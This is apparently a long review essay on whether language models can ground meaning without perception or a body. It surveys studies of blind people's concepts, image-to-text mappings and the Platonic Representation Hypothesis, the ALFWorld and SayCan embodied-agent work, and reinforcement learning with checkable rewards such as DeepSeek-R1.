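Kim and colleagues compared what blind and sighted people knew about the appearance of animals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that in this study both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The likely reason is that people often mention the size of elephants but rarely compare bears with cows. Kim, Elli and Bedny found in 2019 that the two groups disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind participants had relied mainly on remembered descriptions,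 they should have known more about colour than about other features. The researchers concluded that blind participants had instead inferred much of an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. A person who knows that an animal is a bird can infer a lot about its shape and covering, but very little about its colour.

Blind people may also know a fact without using it. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the items into groups. This resembles the behaviour of the models that rated emotions well but left them out of their lists. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. Language seems to pass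 on part of this association between the senses, and seeing adds to it.

These studies show that language can make up for much of one missing sense in a person who has the others. A blind person has climbed stairs, held cups and leaned against larger and smaller things, so they can relate "bigger than a cow" to sizes they have felt. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* examines how touch makes up for missing sight. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people gestured equally often when describing objects they could handle, but that blind people gestured less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle. Blind people can also ask questions when a description puzzles them. A model that predicts a corpus has no such experience and nobody to ask, so it is closer to Harnad's example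 of someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary alone.

In one respect, the comparison understates how informative text is. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A blind adult may never have heard anyone compare a bear with a cow, but a corpus that large probably contains the weights of both.

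## Connecting a text-trained model to images

In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart just by looking at them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite evidence that blind children who gain sight quickly learn to do this. They similarly expect that a text-trained model, which can't use raw pictures, would need only a little training to connect them to what it already represents.

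This prediction is about transfer to perception, which the studies of colour words and maps did not test. To test it, researchers connect a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. They then measure how much training the connection takes and what the combined system can do.

### A linear map from pictures to words

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tried about the simplest possible connection between an image encoder and GPT-J, a text-trained model with 6 billion parameters. They froze both models, so that further training could not change them, and placed a linear map between them, which multiplies each image vector by a matrix. One of their encoders, BEIT, turns a picture into 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The map turns each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size GPT-J uses for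 a token, and the results go into GPT-J's input where words would normally go.

Training adjusted only P, to make the correct captions of about 3 million images more probable. For BEIT, P contains about 4 million numbers, less than 0.1% as many as GPT-J. A linear map can do little more than rotate, stretch and combine vectors, so it should work only if the encoder and GPT-J already arrange their representations in similar ways.

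The researchers compared three encoders. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, NF-ResNet to sort pictures into named categories, and BEIT to fill in hidden parts of pictures without any words. The caption scores below measure overlap with human-written captions, with more weight on informative words. For the questions, GPT-J received either no worked examples or four.

| Encoder | Caption score | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples | Animals named correctly |
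|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 33.3% | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 27.6% | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 24.9% | 31.7% | 13% |
| Untrained NF-ResNet | 4.8 | 25.3% | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| No picture | – | 20.6% | 37.0% | – |

The caption scores are impressive for such a simple connection. With CLIP, the linear map did better than the researchers' version of MAGMA, which scored 47.5 and also trains the encoder and adds trainable parts to the language model. The question scores are much less impressive. After four examples, GPT-J answered 37% of questions correctly without any picture, and adding pictures through CLIP raised that by only about three points.

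CLIP's success is also hard to interpret because its training on captions had already taught it to arrange pictures by the words people use for them. Some of the match with GPT-J therefore comes from CLIP's training rather than from anything GPT-J learned about the visual world. BEIT's caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0 when Merullo and colleagues used a version that had been further trained on named categories.

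The original BEIT is therefore the fairest test, and GPT-J picked up broad features from it. GPT-J usually named the wrong animal but tended to choose a similar one, such as a rabbit for a squirrel. On a list of 85 properties, including stripes, claws and habitat, the animals it confused shared 62% on average, about the same as with CLIP. Probes found less detailed information about categories in BEIT than in the other encoders, so GPT-J may have failed to name the squirrel because BEIT did not distinguish it from a rabbit.

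*Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) extends the method to both directions. It also keeps a language model and an image encoder frozen, and trains linear layers that convert image vectors for use by the language model and text vectors for use with the image encoder.

### How a model links a scene to a word

Wu and colleagues studied how a language model uses information about a scene, which these experiments don't explain. They examined the small models they had trained on transcripts of adults and children, with annotators' notes about the scene. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select earlier tokens and use information from them to predict the next one.

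In one example, the notes record that a child painted a picture of a horse, and the child then says "my favorite animal is the". One head in the seventh layer takes information from "horse" in the notes and makes "horse" more probable as the next spoken word. Wu and colleagues found this kind of link mainly in the middle layers. They also found it in state-space models, a newer alternative to transformers, so the link doesn't depend on one design.

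The training data made the task easier in one way, by using separate tokens for the notes and the speech, which marked the words that described the surroundings. Ordinary text has no such marks, so a model would have to work out which sentences describe a speaker's surroundings.

### Drawing by writing code

A language model can also produce pictures without an encoder, by writing a program that draws them. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested how well versions of GPT-3.5 and a text-only version of GPT-4 could draw shapes, objects and whole scenes in four programming languages. The models could draw a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake and a row of bicycles, but they did worse as scenes became more complex. They had trouble with textures, exact shapes, the places where objects touch, and even digits.

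The models also improved their drawings when the researchers repeatedly told them that the code did not represent the subject accurately and asked for a better version. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as GPT-4. The researchers never said what was wrong with a drawing, so the improvements came from information the models already had.

Recognising drawings was much harder. Sharma and colleagues asked people to draw objects and scenes, recorded the drawings as code, and asked the models to pick the right description from five, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-4 scored 23% on objects and 21% on scenes, while the better version of GPT-3.5 scored 23% and 38%. The models often failed on less typical drawings, which suggests that they partly rely on standard ways to draw things. But a person would also find it hard to recognise a sketch from a list of strokes and coordinates.

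Finally, the researchers used the models' drawings to train a vision network. They combined 80,000 drawings to make 1.3 million images and trained the network on these without labels. They then froze the network and used labelled photographs to fit a linear classifier to its output. The classifier chose the correct category, out of 1,000, for 36% of new photographs, compared with 4% when the network was untrained and 56% when it had learned from real photographs.

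The drawings therefore contain useful visual information, but that information may not be knowledge of what things look like. A collection of human-written programs, which mostly produce abstract patterns and textures, gave a score of 45%, and adding the models' drawings raised it by only about one point.

### Whether text and image models converge

Huh and colleagues explain such results with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on the same statistical model of reality as they improve. They describe images and text as projections of one underlying world, like the shadows on the cave wall in Plato's allegory.

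They prove a version of this for an idealised world made up of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. The networks learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from unrelated ones. With enough data and a suitable network, the similarity between two observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))],

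where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. Suppose that snow and sledges each have a probability of 1%, and that the probability of both together is 0.5%. This is 50 times what chance would give, so K is log 50. The pictures and sentences occur exactly as often as the events, so a network trained on either gets the same value.

Real captions leave out most of a picture, and the proof doesn't cover observations that lose information. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words may not fully convey, and "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. They suggest that alignment would then be limited by how much information the two sources share.

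Huh and colleagues measured alignment in real models using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten pictures whose vectors were closest to the picture's, and the ten captions whose vectors were closest to the caption's. A pair's score is the share of these neighbours that match, so a pair scores 0.3 if three of the ten captions belong to three of the ten pictures. The alignment score is the average over all pairs. Better language models aligned better with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. This is roughly 16 times the score expected by chance with 1,024 pairs, but fewer than two neighbours in ten match. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

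Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the test was too easy. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be one of the few other vehicles, so both models choose it. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

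When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 image-text pairs to 15 million, the agreement between text and image models on each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Size alone doesn't explain the fall, because comparisons between two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between text and image models remained stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

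Longer captions improved alignment up to about 100 to 250 words, but captions of 500 words brought no further gain. Agreement between text and image models was only 51–58% of that between vision models on representational similarity analysis, the method used earlier for colour words. Better language models tended to align better, but this trend levelled off for recent models when the researchers judged them by reasoning benchmarks. It partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

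Another criticism is that the measures can make larger networks appear more similar whatever they have learned. To correct for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared each alignment score with scores for randomly shuffled pairs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. This is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that one measure of overall geometry still trends upward after the correction if researchers prepare the data as Huh and colleagues did.

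Even perfect alignment would not settle what the models' states refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state becomes active for horses and for cows on a dark night. It could represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it could correctly represent "horse or cow in the dark". A second network with the same pattern would be open to the same two interpretations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of data lead to similar structures, but objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so models' representations can't converge on it.

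Koepke and colleagues report that some supporters of language-only training took the hypothesis to mean that developers might as well use text, the most convenient data. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. But a developer who wants to connect a language model to a camera doesn't need the language and vision networks to converge, since training can adjust the connection. The broad agreement between the networks gives that training a useful start, as it did for BEIT.

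### Which text prepares a model for pictures

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of text best prepare a language model to work with images. In most of their experiments, they trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 30 billion tokens of text, changing only the mixture. They then connected each model to a frozen image encoder in the same way. They first trained a small network between the two on 1 million captioned images, then trained the combined system on 3.5 million instructions with answers, about 2 million of which included images.

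This is little extra training compared with 30 billion tokens, but the figure excludes the encoder's earlier training on a very large number of captioned images. The experiments measure how much extra training a language model needs to use an existing vision system. A developer without such a system would need to do much more training.

Han and colleagues tested the systems on 16 benchmarks in four groups. The general group has questions about ordinary pictures, and the knowledge group includes science and mathematics problems with diagrams. The third group involves reading text and charts. The fourth, which they call vision-centric, includes counting objects, judging spatial relations and solving visual puzzles.

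Researchers trained 16 models, each on a single source of text. On vision-centric questions, the best models were those trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or writing about art or food. The success of code is surprising because only about 4% of its passages described anything visual. The model trained on web pages did best on general questions and on reading text and charts.

The researchers then used another language model to label passages as reasoning, visual description, both or neither, and varied the share of each type. Results improved with more reasoning text until it made up about 75% of the mixture. A small amount of visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture in their search contained about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

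They conclude that training on text gives a model two largely separate advantages. One is a reasoning ability that also works on images. Their usual image encoder was trained on captions, so to check that the result did not depend on it, they also tested two encoders trained without captions. Training the language model on more reasoning text improved visual reasoning with all three. This partly answers the doubt about CLIP in Merullo and colleagues' experiment, because here the benefit came from changing the language model's training text.

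The models also explained their answers better, though from a very low starting point. As the share of code-related reasoning text rose from 0 to 100%, the share of explanations that another language model judged logically sound went from 4.5% to 9.5%. The explanations also became six times longer, which may partly reflect the style of the training text.

The other advantage is in perception, and its source is harder to identify. Web pages helped more consistently than any specialised type of text. On a new test of identifying which of four things was in a picture, the web-trained model had its clearest lead on small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues suggest that web pages mention a wider range of things, including details that other text leaves out. But perception depended more on the choice of encoder and on training with pictures than on the type of text. Removing perception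 examples from the training with pictures reduced scores most on general questions and on text and charts.

Scale affected these abilities differently in models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. General and knowledge scores improved steadily with more parameters and more text. Reading text and charts depended much more on model size. On vision-centric questions, the largest models gained most from additional text, while smaller ones levelled off early.

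The broad differences between types of text are more convincing than the exact mixture. Average scores for the mixtures tested ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and all the experiments used the same random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The evidence for two separate abilities is also modest. Across 105 models, scores on general questions correlated at only 0.37 with scores on text and charts, and knowledge scores correlated at 0.33 with vision-centric scores.

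A larger test supports the recipe but not the explanation. Han and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The first used the data mixture they had found best for language tasks, and the second used a mixture with more reasoning text and less visual description. The second model averaged 38.6% on the visual benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for the first. Knowledge and vision-centric scores should have improved most if reasoning text mainly helps visual reasoning, but they rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. General scores rose by 2.7 points and text and chart scores by 2.1.

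### Questions that need no picture

Another problem is that a system can answer some visual questions without using the picture, as GPT-J did. Han and colleagues used this to their advantage. They first trained their two larger models on the visual questions with the pictures removed, then trained them normally. Average scores rose by about 0.9 points and knowledge scores by about two, while scores on text and charts fell. Some of the benefit of reasoning text may therefore come from better guesses about what a picture contains.

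Han and colleagues also asked leading 2025 models about pictures they had not attached. Some models replied that there was no picture, but others answered anyway. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, described an urban street with buildings and trees.

When given the pictures, GPT-5 correctly identified which of four things was present 83% of the time, compared with 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67% for Claude Opus 4. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-5's score fell to 74% for objects that covered less than 30% of the picture. Developers have since released newer versions of all three, so these scores apply only to the 2025 models. The test is also easy, since a system can recognise a cup in a picture without being able to judge how far the cup is from the edge of the table.

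## Text-based household games and robots

A system that recognises a mug in a picture may still be unable to heat one. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built the same rooms as both a text game and a 3D simulation to test whether household skills learned in text carry over to action.

### One task in two forms

The simulation contains 120 kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. For each room, ALFWorld's software records where the objects are and builds a matching text game from that record. If a mug is in a cabinet in the simulated kitchen, it is also in that cabinet in the game. Researchers can therefore train an agent in one version of the room and test it in the other.

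Suppose the task is to put a hot mug on the countertop. In the game, the agent reads a list of the furniture and writes "go to cabinet 1". It reads that the cabinet is closed, writes "open cabinet 1", and reads that a mug is inside. It then takes the mug, goes to the microwave, writes "heat mug 1 with microwave 1", goes to the countertop and puts the mug down. The task takes seven commands.

In the simulation, the agent has to find the mug in camera images and moves in small steps and turns. The command "heat" becomes several actions, such as opening the microwave, putting the mug in, closing the door and turning it on.

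Shridhar and colleagues built an agent called BUTLER, which divides this work among three parts. One part reads text and writes commands, as in the game. An object detector turns each camera image into a sentence such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1". A controller turns the commands into movements, using a ready-made map of the room. To pick up the mug, the controller only has to give the simulator the pixels the mug occupies, so BUTLER never has to control a hand to grasp it.

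The text part learned by imitation. As it played the game, a rule-based program supplied the correct command for each situation. The researchers first tried reinforcement learning, but the agent had to write its commands word by word, and random words almost never form a valid command.

### Text training against 3D training

Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent only in the text games and another only in the simulation, for 50,000 episodes each. They tested both in the simulation, with perfect object recognition and a controller that moved the agent instantly to its destination. In rooms that were new to both agents, the text-trained agent completed 34.3% of tasks and the simulation-trained agent 23.1%. In rooms from the training set, the text-trained agent did worse, completing 27.1% compared with 33.6%. Training in text was also about seven times as fast.

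The lead in new rooms is 15 tasks out of 134, and the researchers reported each agent's peak score, so luck may account for some of it. They suggest that the text-trained agent learned the tasks more easily because nothing went physically wrong during its training. Both agents read descriptions of their surroundings, so this experiment doesn't compare learning from text with learning directly from images. In a separate test, agents that received image features instead of descriptions completed at most 6% of tasks in new rooms, compared with 10% for BUTLER.

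BUTLER's score was so low because it used its own detector and controller. These are its results in new rooms, for an agent trained on all six types of task and for one trained only on heating:

| Test | All tasks | Heating tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 35% | 83% |
| Simulation, perfect recognition and movement | 26% | 60% |
| Simulation, BUTLER's own detector and controller | 10% | 16% |

The agent trained on all tasks lost 25 percentage points between the game and the simulation, and imperfect recognition and movement account for 16 of them. For heating, these two problems account for 44 of the 67 points lost. Part of the remaining loss comes from physical facts that the game leaves out. For instance, the game lets the agent put a large pot in a small microwave, but in the simulation the pot doesn't fit.

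These results support interactive training in text more than passive training on a corpus. A version of BUTLER that learned from a fixed set of expert demonstrations completed only 5% of tasks in new rooms of the simulation. The interactively trained version had another advantage in the simulation, because it tried other commands whenever one failed. Without this feature, it still completed 22% of the text games in new rooms, compared with 9% for the version that learned from demonstrations.

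Researchers still use ALFWorld, but often only the text half. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes it as a text-based environment and gives a language model ten skills to choose from, including opening, heating and cleaning things. A high score on such a test is comparable to the first row of the table and provides little information about the last row.

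### The case for richer environments

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) found that a richer environment can help an agent follow new instructions. Their agent received images and a short instruction, and learned through reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained it to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, then asked it to put the other seven on the bed.

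An agent that learned a task in a 3D room, seen from its own position, succeeded 63% of the time. One that learned the same task on a flat grid, seen from above, succeeded 40% of the time. When the researchers made the grid view move with the agent, the success rate rose to 60%. Most of the 3D room's benefit therefore came from the agent's perspective, and little from depth or realistic physics.

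Being able to move also helped. Hill and colleagues trained an agent to walk up to objects that matched descriptions such as "red ball", and trained a similar network to choose the matching object from a single still image. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent was right 100% of the time and the network 80%. The researchers think that seeing each object from many angles worked like extra training data.

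This evidence doesn't contradict the ALFWorld result, because Hill and colleagues compared two visual environments and didn't test a text game. A text game also describes only what is near the agent, which might provide some of the benefit of a view that moves with the agent. ALFWorld's 3D-trained agent read descriptions rather than seeing its surroundings, so it couldn't benefit from richer images. A fair test would train one agent in text and another on images from its own position, then give both the same new instructions.

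They also trained agents to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box", then tested them on objects that had not appeared in a "not" instruction during training. Agents trained with six objects chose correctly 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while those trained with 100 objects chose correctly 78% of the time. This result favours text, because a large text corpus contains a great deal of variety, which is hard to build into a simulated room.

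### Combining a language model with a robot's skills

In ALFWorld, the text part had to learn household tasks from scratch, apart from some word vectors taken from BERT. A large language model's training text already describes thousands of such tasks. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) used such a model to direct a real one-armed robot in an office kitchen. Its method, SayCan, used PaLM, a text-trained language model with 540 billion parameters.

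A language model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple may reply that the robot could go to a shop and buy one. SayCan prevents such answers by giving the model a fixed list of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". At each step it calculates, for every skill on the list,

score = p(the skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(the skill will succeed | current situation).

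The language model supplies the first probability. A separate network estimates the second from the robot's camera image. It learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed. A failed skill makes no progress, so the product of the two probabilities is proportional to the chance that the skill will move the task forward. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, then SayCan adds that step to the language model's input and repeats the calculation.

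Suppose that someone has spilled a drink and asks for help, and that no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it used only the language model's scores, and would choose the apple, the easiest option, if it used only its own estimates. Multiplying the two gives the sensible step of looking for a sponge. Once the robot is in front of the sponge, its estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.80, and that skill would then have the highest combined score.

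Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan chose a correct sequence of steps for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

The researchers also tested the system without each factor. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the training kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. It fell most, from 64% to 18%, for 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room. When the researchers removed the language model and gave the whole instruction directly to the network that controls the arm, the robot completed none of the tasks. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a smaller language model, reduced completed tasks from 74% to 61%, although the robot's skills were the same.

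This is good evidence that knowledge from text transfers to action, since PaLM needed only a prompt and no training on robots. Only the ability to choose and order steps transferred. The robot had to learn the skill for each step separately, and Ahn and colleagues call the range and quality of these skills the main bottleneck. When they added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 test instructions correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

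### Robots in 2026

Many newer systems use a single model for both planning and movement. To make a vision-language-action model, developers take a language model already trained to handle images and train it further on recordings of robots, so that it produces arm and hand movements. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) credits the model before robot training with knowledge of what things are and how they are arranged in space. It is hard to say how much of that knowledge came from text, because the model had learned from both text and pictures. SayCan's comparison of two language models is cleaner evidence about text.

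*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model combines a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with a smaller network that generates the movements. Its training data include demonstrations by several kinds of robot, failed attempts, videos of people doing chores, and material from the web.

Ai and colleagues found that written instructions leave out details the robot needs. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, and a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to describe exactly. So they also give the model pictures of what the scene should look like a moment later, which another network generates while the robot works. They label each training example with its speed and quality so that the model can learn from clumsy attempts without copying them.

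Developers still need a lot of robot data. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used about 20,000 hours from nine types of two-armed robot, and then 130 more episodes for each test task. Some smaller models skip this general training on robot data. The survey lists one, TinyVLA, that used about 50 demonstrations per task.

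Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets other companies use its latest models. The company, which sells the service, says that starting from its models substantially reduces the data needed for a new task or robot. Customers still upload their own recordings and train the model further.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did equally well on their first attempts with this robot. But the model had learned folding from other robots, so the result shows transfer between robot bodies, not from text to movement.

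Robots still perform poorly on longer and less familiar tasks. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that π0.7 succeeded in 5% of attempts to use an air fryer without guidance, and in 95% when a person guided it. It also can't make toast from start to finish on a single command. Exame notes that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks, which makes the company's claims hard to check.

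In the drawer tasks, SayCan had a correct plan that the robot often couldn't carry out, while π0.7 could apparently make the movements for the air fryer task but needed someone to tell it what to do next. Ai and colleagues can use such coaching to train a model to give the instructions instead, so language can supply the missing plan. The air fryer task may not have been entirely new to π0.7, however. The Decoder points out that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside.

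### Whether planning can do without a body

These results support Hubinger's expectation that training on language would not teach fine motor control. They also suggest that developers can later add motor control to a model already trained on text and images, though doing so takes considerable resources. His proposal to leave motor control out also requires that a system can plan well without it.

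Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, deny this, arguing that even an abstract plan must account for the body that will carry it out. For example, a system can't choose a route through a building without knowing how much headroom the robot needs and whether the floor will hold it, and the answers differ for a robot the size of a child and one the size of a truck.

The pot that doesn't fit in the microwave and the SayCan plans that failed without the robot's estimates are both cases of this, but they differ in whether text could have supplied what was missing. ALFWorld could have included the sizes of pots and microwaves in its text. SayCan's estimates, however, depend on what the camera shows and how well the particular robot grips, and SayCan learned them through trial and error.

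Tan and Jaiswal also argue that most researchers won't accept a system as AGI until it has controlled a robot in the real world for a long time. Even if they are right, this doesn't count against Hubinger's narrower claim, because he wanted a first advanced system that could do AI research, which is mostly reading, writing and running code.

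## Reinforcement learning on code, mathematics and interactive games

A system that does AI research writes a program, a machine runs it, and the system receives the result, so it is no longer only predicting text that someone has already written. Developers now train language models this way on a large scale. The results of this training bear on whether a system has to act to learn, and whether acting in text is enough.

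### The case for experience

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) sorts what a language learner can draw on into five "world scopes". The narrowest is a single corpus, and the next is the whole internet, where most language research stood in 2020. Perception adds sights and sounds, embodiment adds a body that acts, and the social scope adds other people. The paper argues that words get their meaning from people using them to communicate, so no amount of text would be enough. It states that "you can't learn language from the radio" and treats the internet as a modern radio.

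A system can skip steps in the list, even though they seem to build on one another. A chatbot that people correct may have no camera or body, but it has partners who respond to it, which the children who watched German television lacked. This would probably not satisfy Bisk and colleagues, who also want language to be connected to events outside language.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, focus more on the limits of learning from people. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They expect agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports that they also think progress from human data alone is slowing. Hubinger had accepted a version of this point for amplification, since better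 training brings an imitation closer to what it imitates but can't take it beyond that.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the results of an action instead of a person's opinion of it. A reviewer may approve a recipe for an alloy that cracks under load, and only testing the metal will expose the mistake. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog essay on their proposal, objects that people also learn from each other through language. This is fair, because an agent that had to rediscover metallurgy by trial and error would take a very long time to catch up with one that had read a textbook.

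Their argument doesn't require a system to have a body or use images. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they date the new era from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through "continual interaction with a formal proving system". AlphaProof reads and writes only formal mathematics. The argument therefore counts against passive prediction, and a system that acts only in text could meet its requirements.

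Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to using text as training data. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that a system should learn a world model from sensory data such as video. Such a model predicts what will happen next, including the results of actions the system is considering. It predicts an abstract summary of the next moment rather than every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. The system can then use the model to compare actions before trying one.

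LeCun's argument is strongest for everyday physical skill. Someone who pushes a glass towards the edge of a table can feel when it is about to tip, but hardly anyone describes that feeling in writing. His argument is weaker for programs and proofs, because the text of a program determines how a given machine will run it.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan think intelligence needs contact with something outside the symbols, but not a body. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, since language models already predict text very well. In their view, the other three do need grounding, but an agent without a body can still have them.

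*A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) takes the opposite view. It describes the body as the basis of experience and holds that symbols have to be grounded in experience. This may well be how words come to have meaning for people. But as Ma and Narayanan point out, the fact that every known intelligent agent is a living organism doesn't show that only living organisms can be intelligent.

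Ma and Narayanan's premise about motivation is less convincing. They argue that a system that only manipulates symbols can't rank one state above another, so values must come from outside the symbols. But chess programs, which they cite along with Go programs as successful learners without bodies, rank positions by how likely they are to end in checkmate, and the rules of chess define checkmate. If those rules are enough to ground a program, then almost any system with a reward has grounding, and their conclusion amounts to little more than the claim that intelligence requires a goal. A language-only system can also receive human feedback, which they count as a source of grounding.

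Othello-GPT chose the right moves even on edited boards that no legal game could produce. This is a counterexample to the claim about causality that a program can't generalise beyond its training data without interaction.

A reader can also learn about causes from other people's experiments. Someone who reads records of barometer readings and weather can't tell from them whether a falling barometer causes rain. A report that someone pumped air out of a jar, and that the barometer inside fell while the sky stayed clear, shows that it doesn't. Interaction helps most when nobody has done the experiment, or when a learner has a mistaken belief that its reading would never expose.

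Ma and Narayanan also answer the complaint that digital environments carry too little information. They appeal to the sampling theorem, which states that samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if they are taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. For sounds up to 20,000 cycles a second, this means more than 40,000 samples a second. This argument applies to audio files, but not to a system that has only read descriptions of sounds.

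One proposed example of intelligence without a body is a hypothetical agent that browses the web, writes its own tools, and earns money by selling code fixes and small programs. It relies on a cooperative person for tasks that require a body, such as transferring the money, verifying identities and getting past websites that block bots.

The argument shows at most that intelligence is possible without a body. Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is hard to build, and that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition. Hubinger's bet was about what the first highly advanced system would need, so this concession counts against him, even though their conclusion sounds favourable to him. They also do not settle whether text alone can provide grounding, since their conclusion would hold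 either way.

### Rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known example of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. The procedure gives it a problem whose answer a program can verify, and the model writes several solutions, each with its reasoning. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests. The procedure then turns the rewards into scores relative to the group:

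A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the reward for one solution. Suppose that the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and that one of four solutions reaches 5,050. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct solution scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct solution more probable and those of the others less so, within limits on how far one update can move the model. Then the cycle repeats with new problems.

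If all four solutions are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem because no solution scores higher than the others. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Shridhar and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried reinforcement learning in ALFWorld. Pretraining on human text removes this difficulty, so this form of learning from experience still depends on human data.

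DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero, which went from text prediction to reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. Its score on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. It began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, although the rewards depended only on the final answer and the format.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this kind of training can automate any domain if the original model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. A model can even invent its own problems, solve them, check the solutions and train on those that pass.

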